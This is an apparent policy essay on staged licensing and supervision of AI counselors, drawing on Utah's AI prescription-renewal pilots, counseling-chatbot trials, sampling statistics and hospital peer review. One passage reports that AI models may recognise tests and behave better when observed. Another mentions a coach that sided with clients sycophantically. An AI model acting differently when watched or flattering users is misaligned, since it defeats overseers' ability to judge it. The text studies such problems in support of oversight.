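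The largest of the recent trials followed 977 Israeli university students for 12 weeks. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned them to an AI counselor called Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list. Licensed clinicians reviewed flagged conversations with Kai in real time and could contact the student. Anxiety fell by about one point on a 21-point scale in the Kai group and rose by more than a point in both other groups. Kai also reduced depression compared with the waiting list, but its advantage over group therapy was not statistically significant under the trial's strict threshold.

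This is encouraging evidence for a supervised AI counselor treating mostly mild symptoms. Shoshani and colleagues excluded students who were acutely suicidal, had psychosis or were already in psychotherapy. The comparison doesn't show that Kai is better than an individual therapist, because Kai was available at any hour, while each therapy group had about 20 members and met once a week.

The results of a monitored trial depend on both the AI and its supervisors. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* cites the Therabot trial as having no adverse events, which may be partly because staff stepped in 28 times. If a company sold the same chatbot without that supervision, the trial would not show how safe the product was.

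Monitoring also has to continue overnight. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that use of Therabot sometimes rose during periods associated with feeling unwell, such as the middle of the night. A clinic that reviewed alerts only from nine to five would miss some of the hours when clients most needed someone. The trial's lead researcher, Nicholas Jacobson, told Newsday that larger studies should come before wide use and the field should be much more cautious.

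### Supervisors who approve too readily

People who check a system that is nearly always right may start to accept its output with too little scrutiny, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Scult and colleagues cite decades of vigilance research finding that even highly motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. A supervisor reading Ash conversations at random would find about one in 100 that mentioned suicide or self-harm.

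The AMIE study shows that supervisors' approval is a poor measure of quality. Supervisors approved 93.3 percent of messages both from AMIE and from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, yet independent physicians rated the combined work favorably far more often when AMIE had done the interview. A regulator therefore couldn't tell from a company's 93 percent approval rate which level of quality it had. The study can't show how strong automation bias is, because the supervisors didn't know which cases came from AI.

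The regulator could test the supervisors as well as the system. It could slip simulated client conversations containing known mistakes into a supervisor's queue and count how many the supervisor caught. If supervisors missed half of the planted mistakes, their approval of real conversations would count for much less. Supervisors would also see serious mistakes more often, which might help them stay alert. They could also write down their own judgment before seeing the automated score.

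Supervisors can also intervene too much. AMIE's supervisors edited its work often and made some diagnoses worse. A nervous supervisor of an AI counselor might replace a direct question about suicide with a list of phone numbers, which would look cautious but fail to establish how much danger the client is in. Planted conversations should therefore include good replies that look risky, so that the regulator can see whether supervisors leave them alone.

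### Feedback that someone has to act on

An associate counselor whose supervisor says "you changed the subject when she mentioned her brother" can apply that feedback with every later client. Most AI counselors don't learn this way from a reviewer's note. Someone has to decide whether the note describes a pattern, find the cause, change the system and check that the change worked.

Scult and colleagues give two examples. Reviewers noticed that Grow Therapy's safety model was sending people with symptoms of panic to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted the threshold for interrupting a conversation. Reviewers also found that the coach tended to take the client's side in conflicts with other people. The team traced this partly to how much of the earlier conversation the coach could see, because it increasingly adopted the client's view as the conversation went on. After they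 shortened its memory, it scored better on not flattering clients.

That second repair, shortening the AI counselor's memory, could make it less likely to remember that a client had once explained a private code for suicidal thoughts. An associate doesn't forget a client's history when a supervisor tells them to challenge the client more. With software, the team has to retest the new version for skills it didn't mean to change.

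A pilot should record who received each serious finding, what the developer changed and whether the mistake came back. Even a large number of comments would be evidence only of careful reading, not of supervision, if nobody acted on them.

### Behavior under observation

An associate may prepare more carefully for a session that the supervisor will see, and AI systems may also behave differently when they are observed. In recent safety tests, some leading models often considered whether they were being tested. If a model acts more carefully when it suspects a test, its good behavior during the test may not predict its behavior afterward.

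Supervised practice has an advantage over simulated clients here because real clients' messages contain no signs of a simulation. But the supervision itself can reveal to an AI counselor that it is being observed. AMIE ends each interview by telling the patient that a physician will see the transcript, and instructions that mention a pilot or a reviewer would give an AI counselor a similar hint. The developer could keep the instructions identical before and after the pilot and have supervisors read copies of the transcripts without telling the system.

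Clients still have to know that staff are reading their conversations, since they must be able to refuse, and some will mention it. A client who writes "I guess your staff is reading this" would give the system information that its instructions left out. Clients may also hold back. Jacobson told Dartmouth that people seemed comfortable talking to Therabot because it wouldn't judge them, and some might say less if they pictured a psychologist reading along.

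A regulator could check for both effects by continuing to sample conversations after intensive supervision ended. If the system asked about suicide less often, or clients began to disclose more serious problems, the pilot record would no longer be a reliable guide to how the system performs.

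## Provisional licenses and staged release from supervision

Someone has to decide when to reduce supervision. Counselors in California gain most of their independence at once. An associate who receives the full license can see any client alone the next day, including kinds of clients the associate has never treated. Medical trainees gain independence one task at a time, and Utah is trying something similar with AI.

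### Trust in one task at a time

In many states, a resident physician works under a training license that is valid only within the residency program. The license doesn't settle what the resident may do there without help. In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed that supervisors decide this separately for each "entrustable professional activity," a piece of work such as admitting a patient or assessing suicide risk. An entrustment scale describes how much supervision a trainee still needs for that activity. The usual scale has five levels, and Utah's phases for AI that renews prescriptions roughly match three of them:

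| Level | What the trainee may do | Closest equivalent for Utah's AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observe | None |
| 2 | Act with a supervisor present | A physician approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 3 | Act with a supervisor nearby, who checks the work afterward | A physician reviews every renewal after the AI issues it |
| 4 | Act alone | Physicians review a monthly sample |
| 5 | Supervise others | None |

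A resident can be at level 4 for taking a history and level 2 for starting a new drug. Besides skill, supervisors consider whether a trainee recognizes a hard case and calls for help, because one who does may be safer working alone than a more gifted trainee who doesn't. The equivalent for an AI system is passing a case to a person when it should.

There is little direct evidence that entrustment scales prevent harm to patients. Their main attraction is that supervisors using them judge something practical, whether they would leave a trainee alone with a given task. That is harder to judge for software because of the odd gaps in ability described earlier.

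### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah uses regulatory mitigation agreements rather than licenses for AI. These contracts suspend named rules for one AI product for a limited, monitored period. Under the *Utah Code*, such an agreement permits the use of AI "despite a law or rule" that might impede it. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates the terms, but the head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

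The office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, in October 2025. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called the partnership the country's first state-approved program to let AI legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals. The FDA signaled it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

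The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's signed *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* describes how a prescription renewal works. The patient verifies their identity and sends a photo of the pill bottle or label. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, an electronic record of dispensed drugs. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health, then approves a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

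For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each decision before the pharmacy receives anything. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterward. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The signed text requires review of all 1,000 in the second phase, although Fierce Healthcare has reported that physicians would check only a 10 percent sample.

The unit used for the threshold has changed since the signing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now describes the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total and the new one as 250 in each group of medications. Prescriptions add up faster than patients. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle says that many people return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions might come from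 100 people.

Counting by group is still an improvement, because success with allergy pills is weak evidence of success with blood thinners. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes. If the groups match these classes, physicians would have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance for every group to reach the second phase.

Doctronic must report monthly on how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints or harm it learns of. The agreement lasts 12 months and allows one extension of up to another 12, although the office's later guidance says the office can grant two. Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason. A counselor with a full license has much stronger protection, since a state generally can't take the license away without a hearing.

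### Psychiatric refills and stricter thresholds

The Doctronic agreement lists what the state will measure, including how often physicians and the AI agree, but sets no passing marks. Utah's next refill agreement does set them. The state signed it with Legion Health, an online psychiatry clinic, in mid-March 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026).

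According to a summary from the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review each of the first 250 requests in advance, and agreement must exceed 98 percent. They review the next 1,000 afterward, and agreement must exceed 99 percent. Monthly random sampling follows. The department's later page on the pilot, *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, describes the same stages but omits both percentages.

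Legion's AI can renew prescriptions for drugs such as common antidepressants for stable patients, but not for antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. It must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. Regulators call these triggers hard stops. Legion's pilot is closer to counseling than Doctronic's because its AI has to recognize danger in what a patient tells it.

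### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the board didn't know about the agreement until after the pilot launched. The members argued that renewing a prescription requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making," because a patient may need a different dose or have developed a side effect.

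The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that the pilot was still in its first phase, so a physician was reviewing every decision. It also reminded board members that their role is advisory, and suggested that writing the letter outside a public meeting had sidestepped the state's open meetings law.

The state had a good answer about the patients then in the pilot, but not about the later phases. The American College of Physicians made that distinction in its own letter. It acknowledged the current review but objected to the goal of allowing renewals without a physician's prior approval. It also wrote that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe for independent use.

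In response to the objections, the board and the office formed a joint working group that now reviews proposals, and the state removed butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from Doctronic's list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also proposed tighter rules for riskier drugs. For example, the AI would ask about bleeding and recent procedures before renewing certain blood thinners, and the patient would have to see a physician after about 90 days. Entrustment works similarly for residents, who gain independence sooner for some tasks than for others.

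### Results so far, and more pilots

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company rated its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate risks at most. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought harm to typical users was unlikely.

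In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. It referred the other 28 percent to physicians, who considered 69 percent of the referrals appropriate and the rest overly cautious. Overall, physicians agreed with about 85 percent of the AI's decisions.

The state also reported a higher figure of 97 percent, the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate. But the second physician reviewed only renewals that the first had declined to approve, so the second opinion could raise the rate but not lower it. Neither 91 nor 97 percent would meet Legion's threshold.

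Doctronic had started with a much higher number, saying that its AI matches clinicians' decisions 99.2 percent of the time (Fortune, 2026). The company's proposal to the state shows that this figure came from treatment plans in 500 urgent-care visits, not from renewals. This is a good reason to measure performance on the exact task that a license would cover.

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. They know the program well, but their employer needs good results to reach the next phase. The state has since started an independent review. As of the May results, the pilot was still in its first phase, so it had not yet shown how the AI performs without a physician's prior approval.

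Utah nevertheless expanded the program in October 2026, with new pilots for prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). These pilots could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

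The acne and physical therapy pilots are a bigger step, because the AI assesses a new problem and recommends a treatment. The state's guidance for this kind of pilot is stricter in some respects. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. To advance, the system needs at least 95 percent agreement and no missed hard stops across hundreds of cases. The company must report a severe incident within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing everything. Outside auditing firms and academic health organizations check the company's records.

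| Agreement | What the AI may do | Initial review | Published passing mark | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs | Every decision for 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions per group | None in the signed text | Next 1,000 patients afterward, then 5 to 10 percent monthly |
| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Every one of 250 requests | Above 98 percent, then above 99 percent | Next 1,000 requests afterward, then monthly samples |
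| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe skin treatments | Two physicians for every prescription | At least 95 percent, no missed hard stops | Weekly review, then at least 10 percent monthly |

### How much 250 cases can show

The Legion agreement's sample of 250 cases is too small to estimate the rate of disagreement precisely, although the standard looks demanding. Agreement above 98 percent allows at most four disagreements. If physicians disagreed with four of the 250 decisions, or 1.6 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.4 to 4 percent.

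Luck therefore affects who passes. The chances below assume that cases are independent and that Legion must meet each threshold separately:

| True rate of disagreement | Chance of passing on 250 cases | Chance of passing on the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 99 percent | 97 percent |
| 1 percent | 89 percent | 46 percent |
| 2 percent | 44 percent | Less than 1 percent |
| 3 percent | 13 percent | Practically zero |

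A system whose true rate of disputed decisions is 3 percent has about one chance in eight of passing the first stage. It would almost certainly fail the second stage, but physicians review those 1,000 cases only after the prescriptions have gone out, so about 30 patients would already have received a decision that a physician later disputed. Most of those decisions might be harmless in a refill pilot, but not necessarily in counseling.

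Assuming independence also overstates the evidence, because ten renewals from the same patient are likely to be alike, and so are ten conversations with the same client. A regulator would learn much less about new clients from a pilot with 1,000 conversations but only 50 clients than from a pilot with 1,000 clients.

Hard stops leave even fewer cases to learn from, because most patients don't trigger one. Suppose that 20 of the first 300 patients in a pilot should have triggered a hard stop and the system caught all 20. That result is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 14 percent.

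The random review of Slingshot's Ash found that one in 100 conversations involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. At that rate, 1,250 conversations would include about 12 of them. A system that handled all 12 correctly might still mishandle one in five such conversations over the long run. Ruling out a failure rate above 5 percent takes 59 such conversations without a failure, or roughly 5,900 conversations in all.

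### Rare failures at scale

Serious failures are harder to rule out because they should be very rare. If physicians reviewed all 1,250 cases in the first two stages and found no serious failure, they could be 95 percent confident only that the true rate was below about 1 in 400. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases reviewed, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no serious failure.

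Requiring a perfect record would also reject some very good systems. A system that fails seriously once in 100,000 conversations has about a 26 percent chance of at least one serious failure in 30,000. The regulator could allow one failure and require about 47,000 conversations. This would give the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, and a good system would be more likely to pass.

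The acceptable rate also depends on how many people will use the system. A full-time counselor who held 1,200 sessions a year would need more than 800 years to reach a million, while a popular AI counselor might hold that many in weeks. A million sessions would produce about 2,500 serious failures at a rate of 1 in 400, and 100 at 1 in 10,000. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, said of Doctronic in Fortune that even a small error rate can mean real harm when many people use a system.

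A fair comparison would also count the harm to people who get no help, or get it from a worse source. Still, the numbers support raising the limit on clients in steps. A system that has completed 1,250 conversations safely might reasonably be allowed 10,000 more, but its record doesn't yet justify a million.

Random sampling in the final stage will miss most rare failures. If 100 of a million conversations went seriously wrong and clinicians read a random 5 percent, they would read 50,000 conversations and find about five of the 100. If a small service handled 1,000 cases a month and failed in 1 of every 400, a 5 percent sample would have only about a 12 percent chance of including a failure that month. Services have to rely on alerts and complaints to find most of the failures that sampling misses.

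### Why agreement isn't safety

A physician and an AI system can agree because neither has the information that would change the decision. Utah's memo on the Doctronic pilot gives an example relevant to mental health. A patient taking a common antidepressant may have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder since the last prescription, which can make the drug risky. The diagnosis would be in the patient's medical record but might not be in Surescripts. If the patient doesn't mention it, the AI may recommend a renewal, the reviewing physician may approve it, and the case will count as agreement.

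The office considered requiring access to full records but recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share them or to accept a free telehealth visit. It reasoned that pharmacists and telehealth services often renew prescriptions without those records, and that about 22 percent of Utah's adults have no primary care provider. The choice is defensible as a way to preserve access, but it means that a high agreement rate can't show how often the missing records would have changed the decision.

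An agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. Four physicians who want a more recent blood test count as much as four who each see a life-threatening mistake. Utah asks companies to rate the risk of disagreements, which helps. A license should also make certain failures disqualifying, whatever the overall agreement rate.

Very high agreement thresholds can reward companies for taking only easy cases, as Legion partly does, or for using reviewers who rarely object. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If two careful physicians agree about 90 percent of the time, a 98 percent threshold requires them to agree with the software more often than with each other. I would trust a pilot that had 92 percent agreement and explained every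 dispute more than one that had 99 percent agreement and only trivial disputes.

Refill decisions are well suited to this kind of checking. The system can only renew the prescription or pass the case on, and the reviewer can compare its choice with guidelines, test results and the patient's other drugs. A later blood test or hospital visit may also reveal a wrong decision.

A counseling session has no such answer to check. Suppose a client says she is thinking of leaving her husband. The counselor could ask what happened, reflect her sadness, explore whether she is safe at home, or say nothing for a moment. Any of these might help. Clinicians in the K-Bench study often disagreed even on the narrower question of how severe a simulated client's suicide risk was. A threshold of 98 percent agreement on whole sessions would mostly measure whether the reviewers shared a style.

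Reviewers could more sensibly agree in advance on a short list of serious failures, such as ignoring a clear disclosure of suicidal thoughts, encouraging self-harm or telling a client to stop a prescribed drug. The regulator could count those strictly and judge the rest by how clients' symptoms change over time.

### ElizaChat, the closest case to counseling

Utah's first mitigation agreement, in December 2024, covered an app that ElizaChat built for schools to offer to teenagers. The app counts as an AI counselor under the definition used here. The app's conversations cover relationships, managing emotions and personal goals (TechBuzz News, 2024). Before the agreement, the company hoped to get into Utah schools soon (The Salt Lake Tribune, *Young Utahns struggle with their mental health*, 2024).

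The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *ElizaChat* describes a gradual rollout in participating school districts that requires parental consent. The app assesses risk and immediately alerts a trusted adult if a student seems to be in serious danger. The pilot evaluates how the AI interacts with students, how well it identifies risk, and how reliably it involves a licensed professional when needed. These are better measures for counseling than an agreement rate, but the state's description doesn't include the number of students in each phase or the results required to pass.

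The state also says that the app "does not provide therapy." A conversation about managing emotions can easily become what a therapist would call therapy, and the agreement allows for this by giving ElizaChat 30 days to correct conversations that stray into licensed practice, TechBuzz News reported. That may be reasonable for an app that occasionally gives overly clinical advice, but it would be far too slow if the app had mishandled a suicidal student.

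In a school, an AI counselor has an adult nearby who knows the student, which most AI counselors lack. The setting could also make students less candid. A 15-year-old who knows that the app may alert an adult might tell it about exams but not about self-harm, and the pilot would then record few dangerous conversations. The regulator would need to compare the number of alerts with what surveys suggest about students at those schools.

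### Germany's trial period for health apps

Utah's refill pilots advance based on the number of cases and agreement with physicians. Germany instead gives companies a deadline to show that patients benefit. Since 2020, doctors there have been able to prescribe approved health apps, many of them for mental health, and public insurers pay for them. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices decides within three months whether to add an app to the official list.

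A company with convincing evidence can get a permanent listing immediately. Otherwise it can apply for a provisional one, which normally lasts up to 12 months and can be extended by up to 12 more. The app must already meet requirements for safety and data protection, and the company must present early data and a study plan. To keep the app listed, the company must show in a comparative study that it improves patients' health or helps them manage their care.

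The association of public health insurers, which has criticized the scheme, counted 68 apps that the institute had listed by the end of 2024. Only 12 had shown a benefit when they were first listed. Of the other 56, roughly half had earned a permanent listing by then, about ten had left the list, and the rest were still in their trial period. So the deadline removes some products, but usually after insurers have paid for them for a year or more.

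The German rule requires evidence that people who use the product do better than people who don't, which agreement rates can't show. But a provisionally listed app isn't supervised. Any eligible patient can use it from the first day, and no clinician has to review what it does. That is easier to justify for an app with prepared exercises than for a system that composes every reply. A study of a few hundred patients can show that symptoms improved and still miss a dangerous failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations.

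### An illustrative scheme for an AI counselor

A license for an AI counselor could combine Utah's stages with Germany's deadline. The scheme below is an illustration, and no regulator has adopted it. It assumes that the AI has already passed tests with simulated clients and will counsel adults with mild or moderate anxiety or depression. It also assumes that each client has about 12 conversations and that about one conversation in 100 involves suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

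| | Stage 1: alongside a therapist | Stage 2: under a clinic | Stage 3: limited independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | Up to 800, each with a human therapist | Up to 4,000, with a clinic responsible for them | A limit that the regulator raises in steps |
| What the system may do | Exercises and check-ins between sessions | Complete courses of treatment for the named problems | The same |
| Review | Clinicians read every conversation within a day | The same | Clinicians read all alerts, a random sample and every complaint |
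| To advance | 59 conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm with no serious failure, or 93 with one | At most one serious failure in 48,000 conversations, and better results than a comparison group | Full license for the named problems after two years of stable results |
| To stop or step back | A second serious failure ends the stage | A second serious failure, or no benefit by the deadline, ends the stage | A serious failure brings back full review within 24 hours |

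At every stage, staff would answer alerts day and night, and a person would take over when a client was in immediate danger. The clinicians would work for someone other than the developer, and the regulator would plant mistakes to test whether they were paying attention. The developer would have to keep the same version of the AI throughout a stage, or repeat enough of the testing to show that the old results still applied.

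Stage 2 would be large but affordable. Reading all 48,000 conversations at five minutes each would take 4,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for two clinicians. A system with a true serious failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would have about a 92 percent chance of meeting the safety limit, compared with less than 5 percent for a system with a rate of 1 in 10,000.

The regulator could also vary independence by task, as a residency program does. A system might reach stage 3 for insomnia while still needing a therapist's involvement for trauma. It would need a separate set of cases for each new problem.

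The limits in the table are judgments, and a regulator might choose others. A rate of 1 in 10,000 could still mean 100 serious failures in a million sessions, and no reliable figure exists for how often human counselors fail as badly. The regulator could begin to find out by having the same reviewers assess recorded sessions by human counselors, with the clients' consent. If human counselors fail more often, the limit for AI could be too strict. Even so, the regulator should raise the number of clients slowly in stage 3, because a fault in one version could affect every client.

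The deadline for showing a benefit would apply even if nobody came to harm. Stage 2 might last 18 months, long enough to enroll clients, complete their treatment and check on them six months later. If the clients had improved no more than the comparison group by then, the provisional license would expire.

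## Peer review and monitoring by the employing institution

A licensed psychologist still needs a hospital's permission to treat patients there. Before the psychologist starts work, the hospital confirms the license with the state, checks training and references, and searches a national data bank for malpractice payments and disciplinary actions. It then lists the services the psychologist may provide there. A hospital or clinic could check an AI counselor in much the same way, whatever license the system held.

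### How hospitals check their staff

The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, requires a period of focused review for every new privilege. Under the rules in Joint Commission's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)*, this applies regardless of experience or reputation. A psychiatrist with 20 years' experience who wants to start offering electroconvulsive therapy must still be reviewed on that treatment. The hospital decides in advance what evidence to collect, for how long, and when to bring in an outside reviewer. Results from other hospitals can supplement evidence from its own patients but can't replace it. Focused review replaced the provisional appointments of six to 12 months that hospitals used to give newcomers, according to Credentialing Resource Center's *Sample bylaws language for FPPE*.

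At least once a year, hospitals also review everyone with privileges. They may look at charts, complaints and patients' results. They must then decide whether to continue, limit or revoke each privilege, according to the Joint Commission's *Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (OPPE)*.

Many hospitals monitor their practitioners badly. Vargas reports in *Joint Commission Update 2026* that inspectors found breaches of the medical staff rules in 973 of 2,076 hospital surveys in 2025. Some hospitals judged all their practitioners by general figures, such as length of stay, and had no measures specific to psychiatry. Others relied on a department chief's opinion, or had psychologists on contract working without privileges. These are procedural failures and don't show how many patients were harmed. A clinic could easily repeat the first mistake with an AI counselor by tracking the number of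 conversations and users' star ratings instead of the quality of the counseling.

After a death or serious injury, colleagues review the case. Most states keep the reviewers' discussions out of malpractice suits so that people will speak frankly, although the patient's lawyer can still obtain the medical record. A federal law from 1986 also shields reviewers from damages if they follow fair procedures and reasonably believe they are improving care. Confidentiality can also protect bad practitioners. In 2004 Florida's voters gave patients a right to see records of adverse incidents. It is hard to tell whether confidentiality improves reviews, partly because outsiders can't read them.

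### Do reviewers agree about poor care?

Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, asked 30 physicians to read the same 319 reports about patients who had done poorly after leaving the hospital and judge whether medical care had caused the problem. One physician blamed care in 7 percent of cases and another in 68 percent, and the 30 never unanimously blamed it in any case. Agreement was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

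Other research has found similar results. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* cites a meta-analysis of peer assessment that found an average agreement of 0.31, and a later review that found a range of 0.32 to 0.70. Reviewers may agree more easily on whether care harmed a patient than on whether the harm was preventable. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, different doctors examined the same 19 records. Their agreement was 0.66 on the first question and 0.03 on the second, though both figures are very uncertain with so few records.

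Forster and colleagues calculated that if three reviewers all blame the care, they are right at least 95 percent of the time. But they assumed that nearly half the cases involve harmful care, and serious failures in counseling conversations should be much rarer. Suppose that one conversation in 100 contains a serious failure, and that reviewers are as accurate as the average physician in the study, who recognized 64 percent of true cases and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the rest. If three of them independently read 10,000 conversations, they would unanimously flag about 75, of which only 26 would be real failures. They would not unanimously flag the other 74 real failures. Reviewers of an AI counselor would need narrower questions, such as whether it ignored a clear statement about suicide.

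Many therapists also collect outcome scores by asking clients to fill in a short symptom questionnaire every week or two. A therapist may learn from the scores that a client who seems cheerful in sessions is getting worse. Trials of this kind of feedback have generally found small benefits on average. The scores are less useful for judging the therapist, because people often start therapy when they feel worst and would have improved somewhat anyway. Clients who quit may leave no final score. A clinic therefore needs to compare the scores with those of similar clients and follow up with the people who stopped coming.

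### The Epic Sepsis Model

A hospital that relies on a developer's performance figures may adopt software that works poorly on its own patients. A well-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released in 2018. The model calculates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the risk is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

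Epic reported that its sepsis model had an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the chance that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at their own institution and got 0.63. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reports that the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67 percent, even though it raised alerts in 18 percent of all hospitalizations. Only about 12 percent of patients with an alert went on to have sepsis, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from IHPI, a health policy institute at the university.

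Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing codes and dated its start from when clinicians acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model had learned to predict sepsis that staff were already noticing. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded alerts that came after staff had intervened. The developer of an AI counselor could make a similar mistake by counting as crises only the conversations that its own safety filter had flagged, which would make the filter seem to catch every crisis.

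*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* supported Michigan's result, arriving at 0.65 after combining three studies with more than 900,000 cases in total. Malcom reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

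Epic's second version, from 2022, is much better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it at four health systems and found accuracy of 0.82 to 0.92, at least as good as Epic had reported for most sites. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, however, one health system had to set the alarm at 14 points out of 100 and another at 37. At those settings, 74 to 87 percent of alerts were false. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the old version.

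### What a clinic could do with an AI counselor

Bergman, who proposed a federal license for clinical AI, told Penn LDI that the Epic case makes local validation "nonnegotiable." Many hospitals would struggle to do it. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, cite research showing that 61 percent of hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy on their own data and 44 percent had checked it for bias. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and a counseling practice may have only five therapists. Palmieri and colleagues point out that hospitals can rely on a state license instead of assessing every physician's competence from scratch. If AI were licensed too, clinics could skip most of the general testing and check how the system performs with their own clients.

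The clinic would first need a group to make the decisions. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, 2025 guidance from the accreditor Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), recommends a governance structure that can draw on clinical, technical, privacy and safety staff. It also recommends checking a tool more often if it influences care directly. The Joint Commission has since begun to certify hospitals that use AI responsibly. The certification is voluntary and does not cover individual AI products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

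Next, the clinic could run the system without showing anyone its output. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao et al., 2026) proposes such a silent period for AI in osteoporosis care, during which staff would compare the software's suggestions with clinicians' decisions. This works well for a sepsis alarm, which only reads records, but a counselor's reply affects what the client says next. A clinic that offers therapy by text message could have the AI draft a reply to each message while the client saw only the therapist's reply. Staff could compare the two replies, but they wouldn't learn how a whole conversation with the AI would have gone.

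Silent running would be more useful for updates. At the hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, the old sepsis model kept calculating scores in the background after the new one took over, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. A clinic could likewise test a new version of an AI counselor by having it draft replies to real messages that clients don't see, before it replaces the old version.

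Xu and colleagues would also register what the software may do, function by function, and decide in advance what would lead to its suspension. Their design is a proposal that nobody has yet tried in practice. For an AI counselor, a clinic might start with permissions like these:

| Function | Who may use it | Routine check | When the clinic switches it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice exercises between sessions | Any client whose therapist agrees | Clinicians read 20 random transcripts a month | Harmful advice in two transcripts within three months |
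| Intake interview | Adults | A counselor goes over the summary with the client | One summary that omits a danger the client mentioned |
| Regular conversations about anxiety or depression | Adults with no recent suicidal thoughts | Clinicians read all alerts and 50 random transcripts a month, and follow outcome scores | One ignored statement about suicide, or more clients getting worse than expected |
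| Conversations about trauma | Nobody yet | Clinicians read unseen drafts | Not yet switched on |

Most of these limits concern particular mistakes rather than an overall error rate. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) advises institutions to examine the kinds of errors an AI system makes, because they can be less predictable than human errors and the system may make them with great confidence.

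A limit based on outcome scores is difficult for a small clinic to use. Suppose 10 percent of clients normally get worse during treatment and a clinic has 200 clients using the AI. It would expect 20 to get worse, but by chance the number could easily be 25. A limit of 28 would be unlikely to cause a false alarm, but it would detect a true rise to 12 percent less than a quarter of the time. Ten such clinics that pooled their results and set a similarly cautious limit would detect the rise almost nine times out of ten.

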